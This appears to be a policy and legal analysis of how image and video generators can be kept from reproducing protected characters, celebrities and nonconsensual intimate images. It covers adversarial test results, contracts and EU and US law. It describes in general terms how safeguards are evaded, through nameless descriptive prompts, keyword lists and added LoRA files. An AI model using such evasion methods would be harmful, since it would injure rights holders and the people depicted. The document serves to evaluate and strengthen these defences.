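The adversarial part of the test should therefore report effort instead of a rate: how many people tried, how skilled they were, what access they had, and how long they took to get the first excluded picture. Anthropic reported such hours for its weapons filters. A studio could require that ten experienced testers with ordinary accounts fail to produce a recognisable Ford in 40 hours each. A better team might still succeed in an afternoon, but the studio would know roughly how much skill and effort the service had withstood.

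### Fourteen models in Sony's test

The widest published test of this sort on image services is the Sony AI study by Hoag and colleagues. It used 1,809 prompts, nine for each of 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Of each nine, one only named the subject, two added a description to the name, and six used descriptions or keywords without the name. The researchers sent every prompt to three open-weight models, which they ran themselves, and eleven commercial ones. Unless a model refused, it made two pictures per prompt, and a vision-language model judged whether they contained recognisable protected content.

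The table gives percentages of prompts. The first two columns of figures cover the whole test, and the last three show how often 60-word descriptions without the name produced recognisable content of each kind.

| Model | Refused | Recognisable content | Cartoon characters, described | Celebrities, described | Logos, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50 | 17 | 13 | 5 | 31 |
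| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37 | 14 | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31 | 19 | 22 | 2 | 23 |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16 | 40 | 38 | 15 | 55 |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11 | 18 | 15 | 2 | 14 |
| Google Nano Banana | 11 | 45 | 40 | 8 | 49 |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6 | 44 | 42 | 7 | 33 |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5 | 49 | 42 | 20 | 36 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1 | 41 | 19 | 10 | 28 |
| Stable Image Core | 1 | 42 | 16 | 7 | 30 |
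| Stable Image Ultra | 1 | 38 | 22 | 8 | 26 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open-weight) | 0 | 44 | 37 | 12 | 34 |
| PixArt-Sigma (open-weight) | 0 | 35 | 28 | 3 | 31 |
| FLUX.1-dev (open-weight) | 0 | 34 | 30 | 4 | 29 |

As of March 2026, all fourteen models readily produced recognisable protected content. Nova Canvas did best but still produced it for one prompt in seven, even though the researchers had made no sophisticated attempt to get around the safeguards. With 1,809 prompts, chance can move a figure of 45 per cent by about two points either way, and by more here because nine prompts share each subject. Chance could therefore explain the gap between Imagen 3 and Nano Banana, but not the gap between either of them and Nova Canvas.

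Providers seem to choose what to protect. The two Amazon models and Runway's refused about 80 per cent of the prompts that named the subject, including nearly every named character and celebrity. Most of the rest were for logos, and these models refused only 1 or 2 per cent of all logo prompts. A service that can block "Wonder Woman" could just as easily block a car company's name, but there may be a good commercial reason not to, since companies want pictures of their own products. Refusal rates were also similar among models from the same provider, which suggests shared filters or a company policy.

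Averaged over the fourteen models, the results for 60-word descriptions differed a great deal by type of content.

| Subject described | Refused (%) | Recognisable content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 15 | 48 |
| Cartoon and comic characters | 9 | 27 |
| Video-game characters | 8 | 28 |
| Logos | 2 | 31 |
| Celebrities | 6 | 8 |

Superheroes had the most protection and still appeared most often. Their costumes are probably easy to describe, and models have many pictures of them to learn from.

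A service can have a low failure rate without refusing many prompts. DALL·E 3 refused 11 per cent of prompts, yet it produced protected content about as rarely as the three strictest services. Hoag and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety document for DALL·E 3 lists five measures but specifically links only one, rewriting the prompt, to protected content. Rewriting could explain the result, though they couldn't switch the safeguards on and off to check. GPT Image 1, a later OpenAI model, refused slightly more prompts but produced more than twice as much protected content, so a studio that relied on tests of the older model would have badly underestimated the newer one's failure rate.

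The style and length of the prompt also affected the results. Nano Banana refused 34 per cent of the 60-word descriptions of celebrities but only 4 per cent of the keyword lists, and the keyword lists produced twice as many recognisable celebrities (16 per cent, compared with 8). Nano Banana did not clearly report when its filter had blocked a request, so the researchers had to infer refusals from an "unknown" error. Titan refused 29 per cent of 30-word descriptions and 42 per cent of 60-word ones. An acceptance test that used only one style of prompt could easily pass a service that fails on another.

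The detector is the weakest part of the study. Its published accuracy and F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, imply that it found about 86 per cent of the protected content in a labelled set of pictures but also flagged nearly half of the pictures labelled as having none. At that false-alarm rate, every open-weight model would have scored close to 50 per cent or more for every kind of subject in the main test, but the detector flagged only 1 per cent of FLUX.1-dev's results for 30-word descriptions of celebrities.

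The labelled set probably contained many near misses, since the researchers had collected it by generating and searching for pictures of the protected subjects. The detector's error rate therefore depends heavily on the pictures it is given, and nobody can use the figures from the labelled set to correct the main results. That would require people to label a sample of pictures from the main test, which the researchers left for later work.

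The detector may also recognise famous subjects more reliably than obscure ones. Models produced recognisable content 1.7 times as often for very famous subjects as for less famous ones, but Hoag and colleagues warn that this ratio may overstate the difference. A studio that wants to protect a little-known performer should test with a face matcher and reference photographs instead.

Sony has an interest in these results because it owns films, music and games, and evidence that other companies' models reproduce protected content helps it as a rights holder. One of the test characters, Aloy, comes from a series it publishes. A detector that raises too many alarms would skew the results in Sony's favor, but there is no sign that the researchers chose theirs for that reason. It had the best scores of the 14 detectors they compared, and they published its instructions and their prompt templates.

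The bigger gap for a studio is that the test used only prompts aimed at protected content. Titan's 50 per cent refusal rate is therefore consistent with a precise filter, but it could also come from one that blocks half of all harmless requests.

### VN.ai's survey of fifteen models

VN.ai, a startup that checks generative models for copyright problems, published its first quarterly report in October 2026. *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, an article on the Russian film site Фильм Про, summarises the report. All fifteen models surveyed produced a protected character at least once when the prompt didn't name one. Midjourney v8.1 reproduced Hollywood studios' characters more often than any competitor.

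A service that failed in only 0.1 per cent of attempts would still fail at least once in 3,000 prompts about 95 per cent of the time. The finding of at least one failure therefore supports Sony's conclusion that no popular model is free of the problem, but it does not distinguish a careful service from a careless one.

VN.ai's figures on context are more informative, because they concern the kind of rule a brand appendix would contain. The company measured how often a model put a well-known character in an unsuitable scene, such as one with violence or drugs. Midjourney did this for 37 per cent of text prompts, and MiniMax H3, a Chinese video model, did it in 55 per cent of cases when it started from a picture.

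How bad these rates are depends on the prompts. If VN.ai asked for a drunk or violent character, 37 per cent is the share of deliberate attempts that worked. If it asked for something harmless, Midjourney was adding violence or drugs unprompted in 37 per cent of cases. Фильм Про doesn't report the type of prompt, the number of prompts or the detector, so neither percentage is comparable with Sony's.

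VN.ai sells this kind of checking, so it benefits from alarming results. Its founder, Nelson Chu, thinks developers allow so many violations because popular characters attract users and persuade them to pay. He expects stricter developers to set a standard that others will have to follow, which would also bring VN.ai more customers. His explanation of the violations may still be right, and one company's behaviour during 2026 gives some evidence for it.

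### Seedance before and after the studios' complaint

In February 2026, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, faced complaints from Hollywood about its video generator, Seedance. Фильм Про's *Как Голливуд заставил создателей TikTok защищать лица Брэда Питта и Тома Круза* traces the dispute to the release of Seedance 2.0. The best-known example was a generated video of a fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, sent ByteDance a letter demanding that it stop. Disney also sent a letter, alleging unauthorised use of Disney, Star Wars and Marvel characters, according to Hoag and colleagues.

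ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on July 31. On August 17, it signed an agreement with the Motion Picture Association (MPA) to strengthen copyright safeguards on Seedance and its image generator, Seedream. ByteDance said newer versions of the models had stronger protections, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) also reports that the new safeguards followed the dispute.

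The agreement is a memorandum of understanding that covers the models on TikTok, the video editor CapCut and the creative tool Dreamina. *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026) reports that the parties didn't readily share specific details. The MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, said they had worked on "meaningful guardrails" for several months, so at least some of the work came before the signing. DoNews' *美国电影协会与字节跳动达成合作，共同保护生成模型知识产权* quotes ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, as saying that responsible innovation is compatible with protecting rights holders and that the company will keep improving its safeguards. Both sides had reasons to present the result as a success.

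Outside evidence supports this. VN.ai found that Seedance had improved noticeably since the studios' demands, although version 2.5 still produced protected characters from prompts that didn't name them. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* also reports research in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to use protected content.

This happened while the model was becoming more capable. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), Seedance 2.5 makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts up to 30 pictures, 10 videos and 10 sound recordings per request. Any of these could contain an actor's face or voice, so the provider has to check up to 50 files as well as the prompt and the finished clip. The figure for MiniMax suggests that testers should measure requests with uploaded files separately. A good result on text prompts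 wouldn't show that Seedance handles uploaded files well.

Less than six months after the complaint, ByteDance had a version that outside testers found better. Much of what Seedance 2.0 allowed therefore probably reflected the company's priorities rather than a technical limit. ByteDance could have added a list of names and a face matcher before the launch, but it had little commercial reason to do so until the studios objected. OpenAI's quick retreat from its opt-out rule for Sora 2 fits this pattern.

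Legal pressure doesn't always work. Midjourney still did worst in VN.ai's survey more than a year after Disney and NBCUniversal sued it in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery had also taken legal action by then. Midjourney maintains that training on copyrighted pictures is fair use under American law, and a company that expects to win in court has less reason to add filters.

The Seedance case is weaker evidence of how well a determined provider can enforce an exclusion. Version 2.5 still failed on some indirect prompts, and it might have improved partly by refusing more harmless requests. To find out, a tester would have to give both versions the same excluded and permitted prompts and compare their failures and false blocks. Outsiders also can't judge whether ByteDance is keeping to the memorandum, because neither side has published a failure rate that Seedance must meet.

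## What a contract can promise

A studio that negotiates its own licence can decide in advance what counts as a breach. The provider could guarantee that excluded content never appears, or accept a maximum failure rate on an agreed test. It could also promise to run stated safeguards, or to find and fix violations within a set time. The choice determines whether the provider or the rights holder bears most of the risk that the model produces excluded content, such as a picture of Harrison Ford.

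| Obligation | What the technical evidence supports | Who bears the remaining risk | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded content never appears | No general-purpose image service has come close in published tests | The provider | One excluded picture, and proof that the service made it |
| A maximum failure rate on an agreed test | A few thousand prompts can check a limit of roughly 0.1 per cent | The rights holder, for failures within the limit and for prompts unlike those in the test | A failed test |
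| Stated safeguards run on every request | Filters and face matching reduce failures but share blind spots | The rights holder, if the safeguards run and still fail | Logs, and an inspection of the live service |
| The provider finds and fixes violations within a set time | A provider can search its own service but not other platforms | The rights holder, for harm before the fix and for copies elsewhere | Dated notices and removal records |

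A provider can guarantee that its model won't produce excluded pictures even though it knows that some will get through. It agrees to pay for those, as an insurer agrees to pay for flood damage. The rights holder needs only one picture to prove a breach, but it must also show that the provider's model made the picture, since another model could have made it or someone could have edited it. The provider therefore has to keep a record of every output. The contract should treat missing records as evidence against the provider, because the rights holder has no other way to check where a picture came from.

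A promise to stay below a maximum failure rate is easier to keep, but it covers only prompts like those in the test. A prompt that always produces Ford could spread online between tests without putting the provider in breach, so the contract also needs to require the provider to fix known failures.

Providers can most safely promise safeguards, because they control whether a filter runs. They could also promise to check the rights holder's conditions at each request, as Hutiri and colleagues propose. Adams and Reese, a law firm that commented on the Disney licence, expects rights holders to increasingly insist on contractual promises about safety tools. But a provider could run every promised tool and still deliver Ford's face each day. The tools also become less effective as users find ways around them. To check compliance, an auditor can upload photographs that the face matcher should block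 and see whether the service blocks them. Checking logs alone isn't enough, because a deployment error can release material that a classifier correctly flagged.

Under a duty to detect and remedy, who has to search depends on when the time limit starts. If it starts when the rights holder sends a notice, the rights holder has to search. If it starts when the picture appears, the provider has to search, but the rights holder may never learn what the provider missed. One solution is for the rights holder to plant some excluded pictures on the service, with the performer's consent, and count how many the provider finds. If the provider finds 54 of 60, it is probably catching between about 80 and 95 per cent of similar pictures.

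### A sample clause

The draft below combines the last three obligations for a hosted service that makes still pictures. The numbers are illustrative. A written specification like the one for Han Solo defines "excluded content", with a named detector and a panel to settle disputes.

1. An independent tester may test the service four times a year and before each new version launches. The tester sends 3,000 requests for excluded content and 600 for permitted content. The service passes if it delivers excluded content no more than 3 times and refuses permitted content no more than 12 times.
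2. The provider checks every prompt, upload and finished picture for excluded content before delivery. It keeps records of these checks for 12 months.
3. Within 24 hours of a notice, the provider removes the excluded picture from its service. Within 10 days, it prevents the request that produced the picture from working again and reports the cause.
4. The provider pays $5,000 for each day by which it misses a deadline in term 3. If the service fails two tests in a row, the rights holder may suspend the licence until it passes.
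5. An excluded picture is not in itself a breach if the provider has complied with terms 1 to 3.

Term 1 allows three failures so that a good service doesn't fail through bad luck. A service with a true failure rate of 0.03 per cent would pass about 99 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.26 per cent only about 5 per cent. If the contract allowed no failures, the good service would fail more often than it passed. The limit on refusals, 2 per cent of permitted requests, stops a provider from passing by blocking every space pilot.

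The records in term 2 let both sides trace a disputed picture, but they also reveal what customers asked for. The provider could reduce this intrusion on privacy by keeping match scores and a digital fingerprint of each picture instead of the picture itself. The twelve-month retention period is a compromise between customers' privacy and the time a rights holder may need to discover a violation.

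Term 3 has two deadlines because removing a file is much quicker than finding out why the filters missed it. Blocking the exact words of the request would achieve little, because the user could change one word. The tester should therefore add close variants of the request to the next test.

The daily payment in term 4 spares the rights holder from proving how much money it lost. The sum should bear some relation to the likely harm, because American and English courts may refuse to enforce a payment that serves only to punish. Suspending the licence is a much heavier sanction, so it requires two failed tests. A service with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent would exceed the limit on excluded pictures in about 35 per cent of tests, but would do so twice in a row only about 12 per cent of the time.

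Term 5 places the remaining risk on the rights holder, who has no claim under the contract for a picture that gets past working safeguards, as long as the service has passed its tests and the provider meets the deadlines. A studio with more bargaining power could replace this term with a guarantee, backed by a fixed payment for every excluded picture, whatever the provider did to prevent it.

### The case for a guarantee

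Supporters of strict guarantees can argue that such guarantees push the provider to buy better safeguards. Suppose a service receives 20,000 requests a day that come near an excluded face and misses one in 2,000. It delivers 3,650 excluded pictures a year, which at $1,000 each cost the provider $3.65 million. A better face matcher that halves the failures would save about $1.8 million a year, so it would be worth buying for $1 million. Under the sample clause, the service would usually pass its tests without the new matcher, so the provider would have little reason to buy it.

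The provider knows the most about its model and can change it, while a rights holder can't add a filter to someone else's service. ByteDance improved Seedance within months of the studios' complaints, which suggests that providers can often do more once failure has consequences for them.

But the cheapest way for a provider to avoid payments may be to refuse more requests. The only downside for the provider is that some customers get annoyed, so a guarantee without a limit on false blocks could make a licensed service nearly useless. A provider may also raise its prices or decline to sign. Paying $3.65 million a year might put a small company out of business, though large companies could absorb it.

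A guarantee also lets strangers put the provider in breach. Someone who dislikes the provider could deliberately generate many pictures that cost it $1,000 each. The contract could exclude pictures that users obtained by deliberately evading the safeguards, but the parties would then have to argue about each user's intentions. A request for "a cocky young smuggler captain" might come from someone trying to get a picture of Han Solo or from someone who has never seen *Star Wars*.

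### The case for reasonable efforts

Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers should decide what counts as "reasonable best efforts" in each setting. A judge might expect a company to remove specific data from a model and suppress related outputs. If the company did so and the model still produced something similar, the judge would consider whether the company had taken reasonable steps, including steps to fix the problem, rather than seek a massive fine.

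Their reason is that neither removal nor suppression can support a guarantee, and they doubt the technology will improve enough to change this soon. They compare generative models to personal computers, citing the computer scientist Ed Felten's "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Nobody has found a reliable way to build a computer that can do everything except infringe copyright, because the flexibility that allows infringement also makes the machine useful.

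Courts have accepted imperfect results before. In the 2019 case about Google's search results, the EU's Court of Justice required measures that would prevent users from reaching the excluded links or "at the very least, seriously discourage" them. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a court could assess suppression similarly, by asking how hard it is for skilled testers to extract what the company has suppressed.

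But "reasonable" is vague, and the provider has most of the evidence about what it could have done. If a court judged reasonableness by common practice, the standard could be very low. All fourteen image models that Hoag and colleagues tested produced recognisable protected content, so a provider could fail often and still be typical of the industry. An effort-based duty also gives the provider little reason to invent a safeguard that nobody else uses.

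The parties can resolve much of this by agreeing on numbers. If the contract defines "reasonable efforts" as passing a stated test and meeting stated deadlines, neither side has to wait for a judge to decide what the term means. For a public service that accepts any prompt, these terms are better than a guarantee because the provider can tell whether it is complying and the rights holder can check.

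Guarantees still make sense for things the provider controls completely. It can promise to delete Ford's reference photographs when the licence ends, or never to train its generator on them. It can also promise much more about outputs if a person approves every picture before release, as an advertising agency might. The risk then depends on the reviewers, and a few hundred pictures a month are far easier to review than millions a day.

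### What consumer terms do to the user

Providers can't remove their duties to a studio by making users accept responsibility, because the studio isn't a party to the users' contract. But they can try to pass the cost on to users. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of six chatbot services in the European Union: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat. The study used 21 documents collected in November 2025. Two people answered the same 59 questions about each service's terms, and an adjudicator resolved their differences.

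All six services made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs complied with the rules, and liable if a third party complained. None accepted liability for outputs. All six also disclaimed warranties and could change the service without notice. Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts, but no provider explained which violations would lead to suspension and which to termination.

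Pandit and colleagues argue that users can't meet these duties. The output depends on the provider's training data, its model and hidden instructions that the provider adds to each prompt. A user who gets an unwanted result can only change the prompt and try again. All the providers said they used automated filters, but none described how the filters worked. Five of the six also prohibited reverse engineering and attempts to get around the safeguards, so users couldn't investigate the model themselves.

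If a user asks for a video-game plumber and gets Mario, terms like these make the user responsible for the output, even though the provider chose the training data and the user may not have wanted Mario. Pandit and colleagues think such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, though this is their interpretation, not a court ruling. They studied general consumer terms, so their findings don't cover contracts that businesses negotiate.

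Few providers would recover much from individual users. If a provider had to pay $1,000 under a guarantee because of one picture, suing the person who typed the prompt would probably cost more. Closing the user's account is a more useful sanction. It would be fairer to hold users responsible for what they control, such as uploading a film still, deliberately trying to evade a filter, or publishing the result. The provider would remain responsible for what its model does with an ordinary request.

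### When the provider gives the weights away

A provider that releases an open-weight model can't carry out most of the sample clause, because it no longer sees the prompts or the pictures. Bogen and colleagues note that each company that builds a service on the model has to add its own filters.

The provider can still forbid certain uses in a licence or a separate use policy, but many don't. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 models that were most downloaded as of January 11, 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Only 106 of them (21.2 per cent) came with a use policy, and 307 (61.4 per cent) had a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These licences let people use, change and redistribute a model for almost any purpose.

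Even when a model has a use policy, the policy may not bind anyone. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, because the user may never have seen or accepted them. Alibaba, for example, has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, but neither the documentation nor the licences mentioned it. A policy can also conflict with the licence. Chae and colleagues argue that if Apache 2.0 has already granted broad rights to use a model, a separate document cannot legally take some of them away.

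The licence itself may have no legal force. Open-source licences rely on copyright. Copying a protected work without permission is normally infringement, so the owner can attach conditions to the permission, even for people who never signed anything. But copyright generally requires a human author, and a training program calculates a model's weights. Chae and colleagues cite Henderson and Lemley's 2025 article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* for the view that weights are therefore less likely to qualify for copyright than ordinary software code. No court has settled the question.

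If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the provider has to rely on a contract, which normally binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a provider makes everyone accept a ban on depicting Ford before they download its model. One person accepts, then posts a copy elsewhere. The provider may have a claim against that person, but probably not against people who download that copy without accepting the ban.

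Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models so that it covers rights besides copyright and includes the use policy as part of the licence. They would also have websites ask for consent at download and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These steps would make it easier to act against companies that want to stay within the law, but would do little about an anonymous user with a copy on a home computer. Chae and colleagues also acknowledge that providers often have no practical way to detect violations.

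A rights holder can therefore expect useful promises mainly about what happens before the model's weights are released. The provider can promise to filter the training data and to test how much further training it takes before the model can produce an actor's face again. A single face may take very little, in which case the rights holder should object to the release itself. A middle course is to supply the weights only to named companies that sign the exclusion clause, run the filters and accept audits. The original provider then depends on each company to keep its copy secret.

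### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the power to enforce

A provider may also use a contract to limit what its customer does. Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed blog post about the later court ruling, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused.

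On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. In a memorandum, an official cited the refusal and Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". The official also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation, and that this raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the incident.

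The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under one of the laws. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence "slim". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lin found the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model.

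On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the military can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". They also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

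Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism and warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for other technology suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

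The ruling interprets a law on government purchasing, so it doesn't prevent a studio and a provider from agreeing on an exclusion clause. But to enforce such a clause, a provider needs the same power that worried the Pentagon. A studio wants the provider to be able to change its model or filters as soon as a performer withdraws consent. A company that has built a product on the model may worry that a change will break the product. The provider could promise to give notice of changes and keep the old version running for a while, but the old version might still draw the performer. To address this, the provider could put new exclusions in a separate filter that applies to every version, and reserve the notice period for changes to the model itself.

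Limits on use are also harder to check than limits on content. A face matcher can look for Ford in a picture, but a summary of someone's messages may look the same whether it serves a lawful investigation or mass surveillance. The supplier has to rely on the customer's word, records or an audit, and a military customer may be reluctant to provide any of them.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed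 rulings that sided with the executive.

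## What a law or regulator can require

Most people whose faces could be misused with a model have no contract with its provider, so they depend on the law. A law can require a result (the model never produces certain content), safeguards (the provider takes adequate steps to prevent that content), or a response (such as removing a picture after the victim complains). Recent laws on nonconsensual sexual pictures include examples of all three.

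### The EU ban on nudification systems

Since December 2, 2026, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate pictures of real people without their consent. The best-known are "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. The ban also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, in which Article 5 now prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system that makes or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or showing that person in sexually explicit activities. The prohibition does not apply if the person has explicitly consented to that particular use.

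A further paragraph makes the provider liable in only two situations. In the first, making such material is the system's "intended purpose". In the second, the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse. An app sold for undressing people is illegal because of its purpose, while a general image generator is illegal only if it can readily produce the material and its safeguards are inadequate.

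| System | Position under the ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An app advertised for undressing people in photographs | Banned | Its purpose |
| A general image editor that undresses people on request and has no filter | Banned | Foreseeable output and no safeguards |
| The same editor with good filters, beaten once by a new trick | Probably lawful, if the provider then fixes the problem | Adequate safeguards and correction |
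| An open-weight model that does this only after further training | Unclear | Depends on what counts as "significant" modification |
| An editor that only brightens an existing nude photograph | Lawful | It exposes nothing more |
| A system that only draws nude cartoons of politicians | Lawful | The pictures aren't realistic |

The open-weight case matters because modifying a model can be very easy. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain that people can adapt an image model by adding a LoRA module, trained on a few pictures with an ordinary computer. These small files circulate separately from the model, and one study found 35,000 that could generate non-consensual pictures of individuals. If adding a ready-made file counts as "significant technical modification", the ban poses little risk to the model's original provider. Otherwise,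 the provider has to anticipate such files. Neither the article nor its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede it) settle this.

The EU ban on using AI nudification apps applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. This is narrower than the account in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reports that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. A teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate at home would probably have to answer to national criminal law instead.

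### How good the safeguards must be

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Together, these cover all five points at which a provider can intervene, from the training data to the user's account.

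A provider doesn't need every safeguard on the list, as long as its measures match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of forbidden output. It therefore can't defend a poor filter just by showing that its competitors' filters are equally poor, as it could under a standard based only on common practice.

"Sufficiently reduce" is weaker than the article's "reliably prevent". Recitals help courts interpret an article but can't override it, so judges may have to decide how much failure the law tolerates. Neither phrase sets a maximum failure rate. If a service would produce 200,000 forbidden pictures a day without safeguards, safeguards that stop 99 per cent of them would still let through 2,000 a day.

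The word "reproducible" may help. A prompt that undresses people every time is clearly reproducible, even if only one prompt in a million works, but a single result that nobody can repeat probably isn't. On this reading, the law covers working methods of attack as well as the average failure rate, so a provider would need to test both adversarial prompts and a random sample of requests.

The final text also requires safeguards to take account of foreseeable circumvention. What a provider must do after someone gets round them depends on what is reasonable for that system, including whether its release was open-source. This only partly adopts the position of AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated decision-making. In April 2026 it argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when a third party misuses or jailbreaks their systems, and it was particularly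 worried about open-source developers.

A tool meant for making intimate pictures needs a reliable way to collect and prove the subject's consent. An app could compare the uploaded photograph with a live video of the person agreeing, but it would then depend on a face matcher, which needs a threshold for what counts as a match and may accept a look-alike.

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The 7 per cent limit is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

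### From Grok to a new law

The Commission's original proposal for amending the AI Act did not include this ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, political groups in the European Parliament and several national governments proposed adding it.

The idea gained force from a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter photographs of real people with a simple text request. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites findings by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

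On January 26, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Lawmakers and national governments agreed in May to ban AI "nudifier" apps, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes as global outrage over Grok. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57. Michael McNamara, one of the members responsible for it, said he was proud that Parliament had "fought for the ban" (European Parliament, *AI Act*).

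Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones. She argues that the Digital Services Act, which already required very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, should have helped prevent the Grok scandal. Her case is strong for X, because Grok was a hosted model that received plain requests to undress people, and prompt filters and a nudity classifier could probably have stopped most of the pictures. But the Act's duties to manage such risks apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, so they don't cover small nudification websites. The new ban applies to the tool itself, wherever people find it.

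The Commission is using both laws. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop nudification apps from reaching users through their services.

### Removal after a complaint

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing content "after the harm is done" was "not nearly enough". The main American federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, relies mostly on such removal. It makes it a crime to distribute intimate pictures of people without their consent, but not to create or possess them. Platforms must act within 48 hours on a valid request to remove such a picture, and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these platform duties.

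A platform can comply with a rule like this fairly easily. It knows which picture the victim means, and it can search for copies with a perceptual hash, a compact fingerprint that still matches after small changes to the picture. An inspector can check whether the picture disappeared in time. But the rule works only if the victim notices the picture in time, and removal does not stop the model from making another one. The sample contract clause in the previous section also required the provider to stop the same request from working again.

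The NO FAKES bill, as reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would extend this approach from intimate pictures to likenesses in general. It would give everyone a federal right over highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas after a notice. The bill would also make companies liable for products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. A general video generator would usually fall outside that description, even if people often used it to make replicas of Harrison Ford, so his main remedy would be against the people and platforms that spread them.

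The UK gives people no general legal right over their own likeness. In a consultation on copyright and AI that opened in December 2024, the government asked whether digital replicas called for stronger protection. Sharing or creating intimate pictures of someone without consent is already a crime in England and Wales, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 added offences for the tools that make them. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces guidance for police on these offences.

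### Laws that target the tool

Some American states also restrict tools, and the wording of each law determines which services it covers. The table follows Mai and colleagues' descriptions.

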